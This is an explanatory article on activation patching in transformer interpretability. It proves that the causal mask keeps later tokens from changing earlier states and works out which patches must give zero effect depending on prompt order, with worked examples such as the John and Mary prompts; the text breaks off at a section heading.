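# Activation patching and token order: why later tokens cannot influence earlier ones in autoregressive transformers, and what prompt order lets an experiment show

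## How tokens exchange information in a transformer, and what patching does

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network contribute to a particular output. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, copies an internal vector from that run into a run on a second prompt, and measures how much the output changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a model does through its internal computations.

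Most large language models are autoregressive transformers. They extend a text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the ones before it, and inside them information passes from earlier pieces to later ones but not back. The order of a prompt therefore matters for patching. If a prompt gives some facts and then a question about them, the model can combine the two in different places than if the question comes first. A patch that has an effect under one order may be unable to have any under the other.

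### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are mostly words and fragments of words. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, give "cious", "ing" and "pre" as typical fragments, while a common word like "is" often has a token to itself. For every token in its vocabulary the model stores a learned vector, the embedding. The place of a token in the sequence is its position, and in the design that Phuong and Hutter describe the model adds a second vector that encodes this position, so that word order can make a difference. (Many newer models bring position in at the attention step instead, which changes nothing below.)

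The network therefore starts with one vector per position, which a stack of layers then revises. GPT-2 small, which is often used in patching experiments, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position instead of overwriting the vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and later layers can use what earlier layers have added.

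Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. This vector is the *state* at that position and layer, with $h_i^{0}$ the embedding. The equations in Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, come to this for a single position:

$$u_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_i^{\ell}\left(h^{\ell-1}\right), \qquad h_i^{\ell} = u_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\left(u_i^{\ell}\right)$$

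The attention term has no subscript on its argument because it takes in states from more than one position, while the MLP term takes in only $u_i^{\ell}$. A run on a prompt fills a grid of states, with one column per position and one row per layer. "Earlier" and "later" refer to positions, and "lower" and "higher" refer to layers.

The model uses the top state at each position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities for the next token. Patching experiments usually read the logits at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

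### Why attention is the route between positions

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, define the feed-forward block as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position. In their model the block expands 512 numbers to 2048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512. The same weights serve every position, but the calculation for position 7 has no term from position 6 or position 8. Llama 3 and other newer models use a gated version of the formula, and that too takes one position's vector as its input. The normalisation steps around the blocks, which the equations above leave out, rescale each vector using only that vector's own entries.

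Only attention blocks can bring in information from earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding and the step that turns it into logits. This model can only guess the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding feed-forward blocks would not change this, because each block would still have only a single token's vector to work with.

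An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. Each head multiplies the state at each position by learned matrices to compute a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The query represents the kind of information needed at a position, the key represents what is available there for matching, and the value is what the head copies when a query and a key match. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "A scared, winged creature", where a head that specialises in adjectives could match the query at "creature" with the keys at "scared" and "winged", and add the values from those two words to the state at "creature".

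For a head whose queries and keys have $d$ entries, the steps are

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + m_{ij}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of position $j$ for the query at position $i$, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of position $j$'s value in the mixture at position $i$. The matrix $W_O$ turns this mixture into an update to the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make the softmax's gradients very small, which slows training. In matrix form, the weighted mixture of values is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d} + M)\,V$.

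The remaining term, $m_{ij}$, is the causal mask:

$$m_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ if } j \le i, \qquad m_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ if } j > i$$

Every later position gets an attention weight of zero, since $e^{-\infty} = 0$. Suppose a head at the second of three positions computes raw scores of 1, 2 and 3 for the three tokens. Without the mask, the weights would be about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so most of what the head copies would come from the third token. With the mask, they are about 0.27, 0.73 and 0.

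The mask is added before the softmax so that a later token's score cannot affect the remaining weights. If a program computed the weights first and then deleted the third, the first two would stay at 0.09 and 0.24, which still depend on the third token because its score is in the denominator. Adding minus infinity to that score before the softmax removes it from the denominator as well. In practice, a program can use a huge negative number, such as the roughly $-10^9$ in *Long-Short Term Masking Transformer* (2020), whose exponential a computer rounds to exactly zero.

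The mask is needed because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position of a text at once. Without it, the model could copy each answer from the position to the right. The original transformer, built for translation, used the mask only in its decoder, which writes the output. Attention in the encoder, which reads the input sentence, ran in both directions. Most of today's chat models are decoder-only, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) treats masked attention as standard for them.

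### Replacing a state

The method entered research on language models in 2020 through two papers. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues borrowed a technique from statistics for separating a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts swapped vectors between two inputs and called the swap an interchange intervention. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the name causal tracing in 2022 in their work on how GPT models recall facts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise against that name because people use it both for one variant and for the whole method.

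A patching experiment needs two prompts that differ in some detail and, if the patch is to go position by position, have the same number of tokens. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, works through this pair for GPT-2 small:

- Source prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which calls for "Mary".
- Target prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", which calls for "John".

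The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the source prompt and record its states. This is the source run.
2. Start a run on the target prompt. Up to the chosen layer, this target run proceeds as it would without any intervention.
3. At the chosen layer and position, throw away the state that the target run has computed and put in the recorded state from the source run.
4. Let the rest of the network compute as usual. The higher layers at that position now start from the foreign state, and attention can carry its content to other positions.
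5. Read the logits at the last position and compare them with those of the unpatched target run.

Researchers usually repeat this for every layer and position. With 12 layers and a prompt of 14 tokens, that takes 168 patched runs, and the results are plotted as a heat map. In Nanda's map, the lower layers show an effect at the name in the second clause, the only token that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last position without appearing at any token in between. Nanda points out that both ends of this path were known in advance, since the difference enters at the name and the model predicts the answer at the last position. The experiment shows that the effect moves directly between them, and at which layers.

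The map reflects only the differences between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and call for a name, so any components that detect these features behave the same way in both runs, and patching them has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how the choice of pair determines what the experiment locates. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates where the model processes the landmark, and pairing it with an Italian translation locates where the model processes the prompt's language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates what determines which attribute the model retrieves.

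A patch can also replace less than a whole state, such as the output of one attention head, one feed-forward block, or a single neuron. Replacing a whole state swaps everything that has accumulated at that position up to that layer, so it is a coarse but sensible first test. For small components, Nanda proposes using gradients to estimate the effects of all patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. This estimate is poor for whole residual-stream states, so those still need actual patching runs.

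### Measuring the effect

The common yardstick is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. For the pair above it is

$$LD = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

Anything that raises the logits of both names equally, such as a component that detects that a name should come next, cancels out of the logit difference. It can still change each name's probability, and probabilities respond unevenly to changes in logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

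To compare results across prompts, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the change:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{target}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{target}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the patch left the logit difference of the target run where it was, and a score of 1 that it moved the difference all the way to that of the source run. Some invented numbers:

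| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source run | 15 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Target run, no patch | 12 | 15 | −3 | 0 |
| Target run, patch that carries the name | 14.5 | 13 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Target run, patch that merely wrecks the computation | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row shows that a patch can score 0.5 without transferring anything, by removing the target run's strong preference for "John" and making the two names equally likely. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also looking at the two logits separately. In the table, the drop in the logit of "Mary" shows that the patch damaged the run.

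The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In this example, a patched difference of 3.6 would give 1.1, and one of −3.6 would give −0.1. Barez and colleagues warn that the score also becomes erratic when the two unpatched runs hardly differ, because the denominator is then close to zero.

### Restoring and damaging

Papers often call one prompt clean and the other corrupted. Copying a state from the clean run into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether that state is enough to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the model can keep the right answer without the intact state. This is called noising, even when no random noise is added. The direction makes little difference with the John and Mary prompts, because each is an ordinary sentence with its own right answer, but it matters a good deal when the corrupted prompt does not pose the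 task at all.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. A head in the lowest layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring only the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because the neuron receives "Nobel" with the wrong second word. Restoring the neuron's output does. A restoring experiment therefore reveals the neuron but not the head. A damaging experiment reveals both, along with the embeddings of the two words.

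When either of two components is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the behavior, but damaging one shows no effect because the other still works. In real models, some attention heads become active only when another head fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Nanda regards a successful restoration as much stronger evidence than an effect from damage, which seems fair. A null result is harder to interpret with either method, because a component that the model uses can score zero when restored if it needs another component, or when damaged if another component can replace it.

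### Replacing tokens or adding noise

There are two common ways to produce the corrupted run. One is to replace the tokens that matter with the same number of similar ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The other is to keep the prompt and add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of those tokens. Zhang and Nanda scale the noise to three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, following the original causal tracing experiments. Adding noise doesn't require a second prompt, but it leaves the experiment without a natural second answer to use in the logit difference.

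Noise and token replacement can give different results. Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. The patching effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but barely any peak with token replacement. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the two methods identified different sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small. With noise, one head in the lowest layer appeared to harm performance on the task, although previous work had found that it helped.

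Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training, because a noised embedding corresponds to no token. The attention patterns are consistent with this. With replaced tokens, the heads that copy the answer behaved as they do on a normal sentence, with the two names exchanged, but under noise the lowest-layer head largely lost its usual pattern. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not dismiss results obtained with noise, though they still recommend token replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peaks. Another weakness of noise is that results depend on the amount used. At a level only slightly below the original one, the model can still give the correct answer, which leaves no damage for a patch to repair.

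## Why later tokens cannot change earlier states, and which patching results follow

The causal mask prevents each position from attending to later positions in a single attention step. Information also can't move backward over several layers, for example from position 9 to position 7, even in a model that stacks dozens of these steps. The proof takes only a few lines, and we can derive several patching results from it before running the model.

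### The proof

The claim is that, for fixed weights, the state at position $i$ after any layer depends on the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_i$ and on nothing that comes after them:

$$h_i^{\ell} = f_i^{\ell}(x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

We prove the claim by induction over layers. It holds at layer 0 because $h_i^0$ is just the embedding of $x_i$. For the inductive step, we assume it holds at every position after layer $\ell-1$ and consider what layer $\ell$ does at position $i$.

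1. The query $q_i$ comes from $h_i^{\ell-1}$, which depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_i$.
2. For a position $j \le i$, the key $k_j$ and value $v_j$ come from $h_j^{\ell-1}$. That state depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_j$, all of which are among $x_1, \dots, x_i$.
3. The mask removes every position $j > i$ from the softmax, which leaves the head's output as

$$\mathrm{out}_i = W_O\, \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}\; v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

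4. The model adds the heads' outputs to $h_i^{\ell-1}$ and applies the normalisation and the feed-forward block, which use the vector at position $i$ and no other.

Every quantity in these steps depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_i$, so the claim also holds after layer $\ell$, and therefore after every layer. This rules out the detour as well. Each step of any route through the network stays at the same position or moves to a later one, so the route cannot end at an earlier position than it started.

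The argument does not depend on the values of the weights. It requires that attention be the only route between positions and that the mask apply at every attention step, and some architectures break one of these conditions. In *Post-Boundary Bridge*, a paper on more efficient attention patterns, Yang (2026) turns the same induction into a rule for tracking dependencies. Each state has a list of the positions it could depend on, which starts with only its own. Each layer adds the lists of all the positions that the attention step can read. Under the ordinary causal mask, the list at position $i$ contains positions 1 to $i$ after one layer, and no further layer can extend it. Yang points out that training may leave a permitted path unused but cannot create a path from a position outside the list.

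Yang also tested one of the trained models with attention that cannot cross the boundaries between blocks of 128 tokens. The token needed for the answer was on the far side of a boundary. On 1,280 groups of such prompts, accuracy in choosing among four candidates was exactly 25%, which is chance. Supplying the right token instead of a wrong one raised the log-probability of the correct answer by less than $10^{-8}$. The blocked path here ran from an earlier token to a later one, but the same reasoning applies to causal masking, which blocks paths from later tokens to earlier ones.

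The property can be less obvious in newer designs. *InfuseLoop* (2026) proposes a transformer that passes tokens through its layers several times in overlapping cycles, and its indices make one connection look as if it runs from position $t+1$ back to position $t$. The paper therefore proves a lemma that a state depends only on tokens the model has received by the cycle in which it computes that state. The proof is by induction over cycles and, within each cycle, over layers.

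### Derivatives and mutual information

Papers often state the result in one of two other forms. The first uses derivatives. Tokens are discrete, so the thing to vary is a later token's embedding, or more generally any state at a later position:

$$\frac{\partial h_i^{m}}{\partial h_j^{\ell}} = 0 \qquad \text{for } j > i \text{ and } m \ge \ell$$

This derivative is zero at every possible input, so even large changes have no effect. If it were zero at only one input, it would rule out an effect only from very small changes to that input.

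The second form comes from information theory. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, use it to explain why models do worse on multiple-choice questions when the passage comes last. Write $H$ for entropy, the amount of uncertainty left in a quantity, and $x_{>i}$ for all tokens after position $i$. Then

$$I\left(h_i^{\ell};\, x_{>i} \mid x_{\le i}\right) = H\left(h_i^{\ell} \mid x_{\le i}\right) - H\left(h_i^{\ell} \mid x_{\le i},\, x_{>i}\right) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

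The tokens up to $i$ determine the state at $i$ exactly, so once they are known, the later tokens add no information about it. Without conditioning on the prefix, the mutual information between the state and the later tokens is usually positive, because text is predictable. For example, the state at "Barack" can be used to predict the next token well, but that state would be the same if the next token were "Smith".

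*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) considers a model in which each position has its own copy of the weights. The output at position $i$ would then depend only on the tokens and weight copies at positions 1 to $i$. Real models use the same weights at every position, so training on later predictions can still shape how the model computes earlier states, but this happens before the model receives the prompt.

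### A toy calculation

A network small enough to work by hand shows the effect of the mask. Each token is a number, and each layer updates every position by adding the mean of the numbers that position can read, including its own. With the mask, the second position of the input (2, 4, 6) reads 2 and 4, whose mean is 3, so its value after one layer is 4 + 3 = 7. Without the mask, it reads all three numbers, whose mean is 4, so its value is 4 + 4 = 8. The table gives the results for this input and for one that differs only in its last token.

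| | Input (2, 4, 6) | Input (2, 4, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| With the mask, after one layer | (4, 7, 10) | (4, 7, 14) |
| With the mask, after two layers | (8, 12.5, 17) | (8, 12.5, 22.3) |
| Without the mask, after one layer | (6, 8, 10) | (7, 9, 14) |
| Without the mask, after two layers | (14, 16, 18) | (17, 19, 24) |

With the mask, changing the third token from 6 to 9 leaves the first two positions unchanged after both layers. Without the mask, the change reaches every position in the first layer. After that layer, the third position has the same value with or without the mask, because it can read every position in both cases. Its value differs between the two networks only after the second layer, where the unmasked network averages over earlier positions' states that already depend on the third token.

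We can patch the toy network by using (2, 4, 9) as the source run and (2, 4, 6) as the target run, replacing one state after the first layer, and reading the third number after the second layer. With the mask, the patch at the first position replaces 4 with 4 and the patch at the second replaces 7 with 7, so both have a recovery of 0. The patch at the third position has a recovery of 1. Without the mask, the three recoveries are about 0.06, 0.06 and 0.89. The first two effects are small but real, so a researcher could reasonably ask what those states contribute. In the masked network there is no such effect to explain, because both runs have the same number at each of those positions.

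Changing an earlier token can change later states. For the input (5, 4, 6), the masked network gives (10, 8.5, 11) after one layer. The second token is still 4, but its state has moved from 7 to 8.5 because it also depends on the first token.

### Cached keys and values

Cached text generation depends on this property. A model runs once per new token, and at each step it needs the keys and values of all the text so far. Hugging Face's documentation page *Caching* explains that, under the causal mask, a token's representation never changes once the model has processed it, so the program can store its keys and values in each layer and reuse them. To predict token 1,001, the model computes states only for position 1,000 and reads the stored keys and values of the 999 positions before it. The attention computation per step then grows linearly with the length of the text, rather than quadratically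 as it would if the model recomputed everything. If a new token could alter earlier states, the stored keys and values would be out of date after one step, and cached generation would diverge from the full computation.

Providers also reuse these copies between users. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how this works in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. When a new request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the program takes the stored keys and values for the shared part and computes only the rest, which leaves the model's output unchanged. It files the copies in blocks, and it identifies a block by the tokens inside it together with all the tokens before it. Those are exactly the tokens on which, by the proof, the block's keys and values can depend. (DiffusionGemma, a model that also has a mode with attention in both directions, writes to its cache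 only in its causal mode, according to vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026).)

Two requests that start with the same long document and end with different questions have the same form as a patching pair with the facts first. The server can use one stored copy of the document's states for both requests, so patching one of those states from one request into the other would replace a vector with an identical one.

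### Patches with a guaranteed zero

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) defines a patched run by the order in which the model computes its states. The model computes each state after the states it depends on, which lie in lower layers at the same or earlier positions. A patch at position $p$ after layer $\ell$ can therefore change only the patched state and the states in higher layers at position $p$ or later. It follows that three kinds of patch have exactly zero effect, whatever the model's weights.

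Suppose the source and target prompts first differ at token position $d$. By the proof, every state before $d$ is the same in both runs, at every layer, so patching there changes nothing. This also holds for smaller components at these positions, such as a head's output or a single neuron, for several such positions patched together, and for both restoring and damaging experiments. If the corrupted run is made by adding noise to the embeddings, $d$ is the first position with noise. The first differing token is not always in the first differing word. The result covers only states patched into the position they came from, so it does not apply to a state moved from position 5 to position 3.

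Patching a state cannot change the logits at earlier positions. This doesn't matter when the output is read at the end of the prompt, because there are no later positions to patch, but it does matter when the answer has several tokens. To score the answer "New York", a researcher appends it to the prompt and reads the logit of "New" at the last position of the prompt and the logit of "York" at the position of "New". Patching the state at "New" can change the logit of "York" but not the logit of "New", and patching the state at "York" can change neither.

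Patching a top-layer state has no effect on the output if the output is read at a different position. A state can affect other positions only through the keys and values of a higher layer. No layer comes after the top one, so the model uses the top-layer state at each position only to predict the next token. Patching a state one layer lower can still affect the output at a later position, because the top layer computes keys and values from that state.

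The gradient method from *Attribution Patching* reproduces all three zeros. It estimates the effect of a patch as

$$\left(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial LD}{\partial h_{\text{target}}}$$

For a patch at a position before the first differing token, the first factor is zero because the two states are equal. For the other two kinds of patch, the states may differ greatly, but the second factor is zero because no path leads from the patched state to the logits.

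Other patches always give a recovery of exactly 1. If the prompts differ in one token, replacing that token's embedding turns the target prompt into the source prompt. Replacing the top-layer state at the last position also gives 1, because it reproduces the source run's logits. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how trained prefixes change a model's verdicts on syllogisms, leaves the top layer out of its patching experiments for roughly this reason.

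In practice, a guaranteed zero may come out as something like $10^{-6}$, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. Anything much larger points to a mistake in the code, such as prompts whose tokens do not line up, so these cells are worth checking first.

These zeros are not evidence about what the model has learned, because the causal mask guarantees them and they would also appear in a network with random weights. The forward pass has no operation through which token 9 could alter the state at position 7, so patching finer components or using a more sensitive metric will not reveal any influence. By contrast, a null result at a backup head can hide a real contribution that a better experiment may reveal.

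### Layers that share keys and values

In most models the top-layer zeros occupy a single row of the heat map. Some recent models have many more such rows, because their upper layers do not make their own keys and values. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) had to account for this. Its models could answer a question alone or consult an expert at a stated cost, and the experiment copied states between runs with different costs, at the number giving the cost and at the last position of the prompt. In one of the models, Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it, the last 18 of the 42 layers reuse keys and values from lower layers. The paper notes that later computation never reads the states at non-final positions from layer 23 onward.

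If the layers are numbered 0 to 41, layers 0 to 23 make their own keys and values and layers 24 to 41 do not. At the cost number, layer 23 makes its key and value from the state after layer 22, and the last position can read them. The state after layer 23 goes into layer 24, which uses it only for a query and an update at the same position. The layers above do the same, so no other position can read that state. In this model's heat map, 19 of the 42 rows are therefore zero at every position except the last, compared with one row in an ordinary model of the same depth.

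Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) confirms the ratio of 18 to 42 and gives 20 to 35 for the smaller E2B. According to *Who Should Score the Cache?* (2026), a study of which tokens a model can safely drop from memory, E2B writes its shared cache for long-range attention at layer 14 and reads it again at layers 19, 24, 29 and 34. By the same reasoning, nothing reads its non-final states from layer 14 onward, which accounts for 21 of the 35 rows. The design is meant to save memory, and the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka estimates that it saves about 6 GB for E4B with a context of 128,000 tokens.

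*You Only Cache Once* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used this idea before Gemma 4, in a model whose lower half of layers produces one set of keys and values that the entire upper half reuses. When this model processes a prompt, it can skip the upper half for the earlier tokens "without changing the final output". For a prompt of 512,000 tokens, this shortcut and more efficient attention in the lower half together cut the processing time from 180 seconds to less than six. A program that uses the shortcut never computes the earlier tokens' unread upper-layer states, so an experiment cannot patch them.

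Shared layers can make a heat map misleading. Suppose that patches at the cost number in Gemma-4-E4B have an effect up to layer 22 and none above. In an ordinary model, this would suggest that the information has left that position by layer 23. In Gemma, the last position may still be reading it at much higher layers, from keys and values computed at layer 23 or below. The edge in the map marks the last layer that computes new keys and values, and the transfer could happen at any layer above it.

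The same flat region can be an empirical finding in another model. For most of the facts they tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, Hochman and colleagues could freeze the state at the entity's name, such as "Angela Merkel", from an early or middle layer upward and still get the right answer. These models have no shared layers, so later positions could have used whatever the upper layers added at the name. The experiment showed that the models had learned to answer correctly without those additions for most of the facts.

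### How prompt order decides where the zeros fall

Take a prompt with two parts, some facts and a question about them:

- Question-last order: "The cup is red and the hat is blue. What color is the cup? Answer:"
- Question-first order: "What color is the cup? The cup is red and the hat is blue. Answer:"

Between runs, a researcher can change the question by asking about the hat, or change the facts by making the cup green. This choice and the order of the prompt's parts determine which positions can show an effect in the layers whose states the model still uses.

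| Prompt order | What differs between the runs | Patch at fact positions | Patch at question positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, then question | The question | Guaranteed zero | Effect possible from the first changed token on |
| Facts, then question | The facts | Effect possible from the first changed token on | Effect possible, though the tokens are the same |
| Question, then facts | The facts | Effect possible from the first changed token on | Guaranteed zero |
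| Question, then facts | The question | Effect possible, though the tokens are the same | Effect possible from the first changed token on |

Each zero occurs because the patched part comes first and is identical in both runs, so its states are identical too. When the changed part comes first, the tokens in the other part still match but their states may differ, just as the state at the middle 4 in the toy network changed from 7 to 8.5. "Effect possible" means only that the token order allows an effect, and an experiment is needed to find out whether there is one. An effect is possible at the last position of the prompt in all four cases.

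Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model marks the relevant fact at its own position, so that the state at "red" encodes that the question is about the cup. No causal transformer can do this when the facts come before the question, so running the patch adds nothing. The model may or may not do it when the question comes first.

If both the facts and the question differ between the two runs, patching at the fact positions can have an effect even when the question comes last. The source run's states at those positions still depend only on the source facts, so replacing the source question with any other text, or deleting it, would leave the copied vectors exactly the same. Any effect is therefore due to the facts, however much the two questions differ.

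### The John and Mary pair

For the pair from GPT-2 small, about two thirds of the heat map can be worked out before running the experiment. The prompts were "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with "Mary gave". Only the tenth of the 14 tokens differs. The nine positions before it must show zero recovery in all 12 layers, which accounts for 108 of the 168 cells. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda records the state as it enters each layer, so the lowest row contains plain embeddings. At the four positions after the second name, these embeddings are the same in both prompts, which makes four more zeros. Patching the embedding of the name itself gives a recovery of exactly 1. That leaves 55 cells in which the experiment could have turned out differently. Recording the state after each layer gives the same count, but the five fixed results are then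 in the top row.

The patching effects in the first clause are zero because both runs have the same first clause, so swapping its states between them changes nothing. Later positions still use both names from that clause. "Mary" is the right completion only because the first clause introduced her, and "John" is wrong because his name has already appeared there. Zhang and Nanda describe the heads involved. One head in the lowest layer is active at the second "John", attends to the first and signals that the name is a repeat. At the last position, the heads that copy the answer gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to "Mary" in 500 sentences of this type.

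To see the first "John" at work, the prompts have to differ there. One suitable pair is

- Source prompt: "When Paul and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", which calls for "Paul".
- Target prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", which calls for "John".

Now only the second token differs, and the measure becomes the logit of "Paul" minus the logit of "John". Patching the embedding of that token must give a recovery of 1. In higher layers, the map can show up to which layer the answer is available only at the first name and which later positions receive it. Only the column for "When" must be zero at every layer.

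In this pair the first name is the answer, but in the original source prompt it was the repeated name. To test that role, an experimenter can keep "John gave" in both prompts and open one of them with "When Paul and Mary". That version repeats no name, so patching its second position into the original prompt tests how far the preference for "Mary" over "John" depends on the repetition. The Paul version has two acceptable answers, "Paul" and "Mary", so it is best to look at the logits of all three names separately.

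Another change Nanda suggests is to keep the "Mary gave" target and patch from "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to". The answers still differ, but each is now the first name in its sentence. In the original pair, the answer's identity and position changed together, so patching could not distinguish a component that tracks one from a component that tracks the other. Nanda also mentions putting a third name in the second clause, but that would not help with the first "John", because the first nine tokens would still match.

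## Why earlier states can still predict later tokens

Language models sometimes choose a word to fit one that comes after it. Qwen-3 14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", and "an" is right only because "accountant" follows. The causal mask prevents the later word from influencing the earlier one, but Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found features for "accountant" already active at "is". (A feature is a component of the model's internal activity that responds to a recognisable concept.) Switching such features off made the model less likely to write "an" where "an" was correct. The state at "is" depends only on the text up to that point, and it influences both of the words that follow.

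An earlier state can help cause a later token but cannot be changed by it. Patching measures this forward influence. Training adds a different kind of dependence, because errors at later positions change the weights that the model uses at earlier ones. Earlier states can therefore come to hold information that is useful only at later positions.

If an earlier state predicts a later token, that is weak evidence of anything more than a correlation. If a program always picks the model's most likely token, the prompt determines the whole continuation, so a state at the end of the prompt could in principle predict every word of it. If the program samples tokens at random, the state can reflect that one ending is more likely than another, but not which ending the program will draw.

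### How later errors train earlier computations

The total training loss is the sum of the losses at the individual positions. Write $\mathcal{L}_j$ for the loss at position $j$ and, as before, imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights. Since the loss at $j$ depends only on copies 1 to $j$, the gradient for the shared weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \mathcal{L}_j$$

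A text with three positions gives six gradient terms. The three with $i = j$ improve each position's own prediction. The other three adjust the computation at an earlier position to reduce the error at a later one. These gradients travel back through attention, along the paths that carried information forward. They change the weights for the next run but not the states of the current run.

In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine introduced two explanations for why earlier states are useful later. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes information because it will help predict later tokens, even though it does not help predict the next one. Under *breadcrumbs*, the information that best predicts the next token also happens to be useful later. For example, a model reading a court report has to represent the legal setting to predict the next word, and the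 same information helps forty words later.

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues used what they call myopic training, which omits the terms for $j > i$. Each position still reads the earlier states, but training treats those states as constants when computing gradients. Gradients from the later error still reach the weights that turn an earlier state into keys and values, but not the computation that produced the state. Training therefore does not reward a position for preparing something it does not need itself. If the myopic model does worse than an ordinary one, the difference estimates how much pre-caching contributes.

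### A task that rewards preparation

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which preparation clearly pays. Position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a bit $z_n$ that equals 1 with probability $p$. The model has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The answer is the current number when the bit is 0, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers $x$ when the bit is 1. The answer at position $n$ never uses $\sin(10\,x_n)$, but a two-layer transformer can still compute that value there in the first layer, so that later positions only have to add up ten sines in the second. Otherwise, the second layer would have to read ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once.

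The ordinary models learned the task and the myopic ones mostly failed. Across four values of $p$, the scaled error was between 0.003 and 0.096 with ordinary training and between 0.97 and 1.26 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. A linear probe (a linear map fitted to read a quantity from a state) also recovered $\sin(10\,x_n)$ at position $n$ after the first layer of the ordinary models. The probe could hardly have derived it from the input, since $x_n$ and $\sin(10\,x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation. At $p = 0.01$, there is about a 90% chance that a given sine is not used at any of the next ten positions, but the model still learned to compute it in advance.

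### Pre-caching in language models

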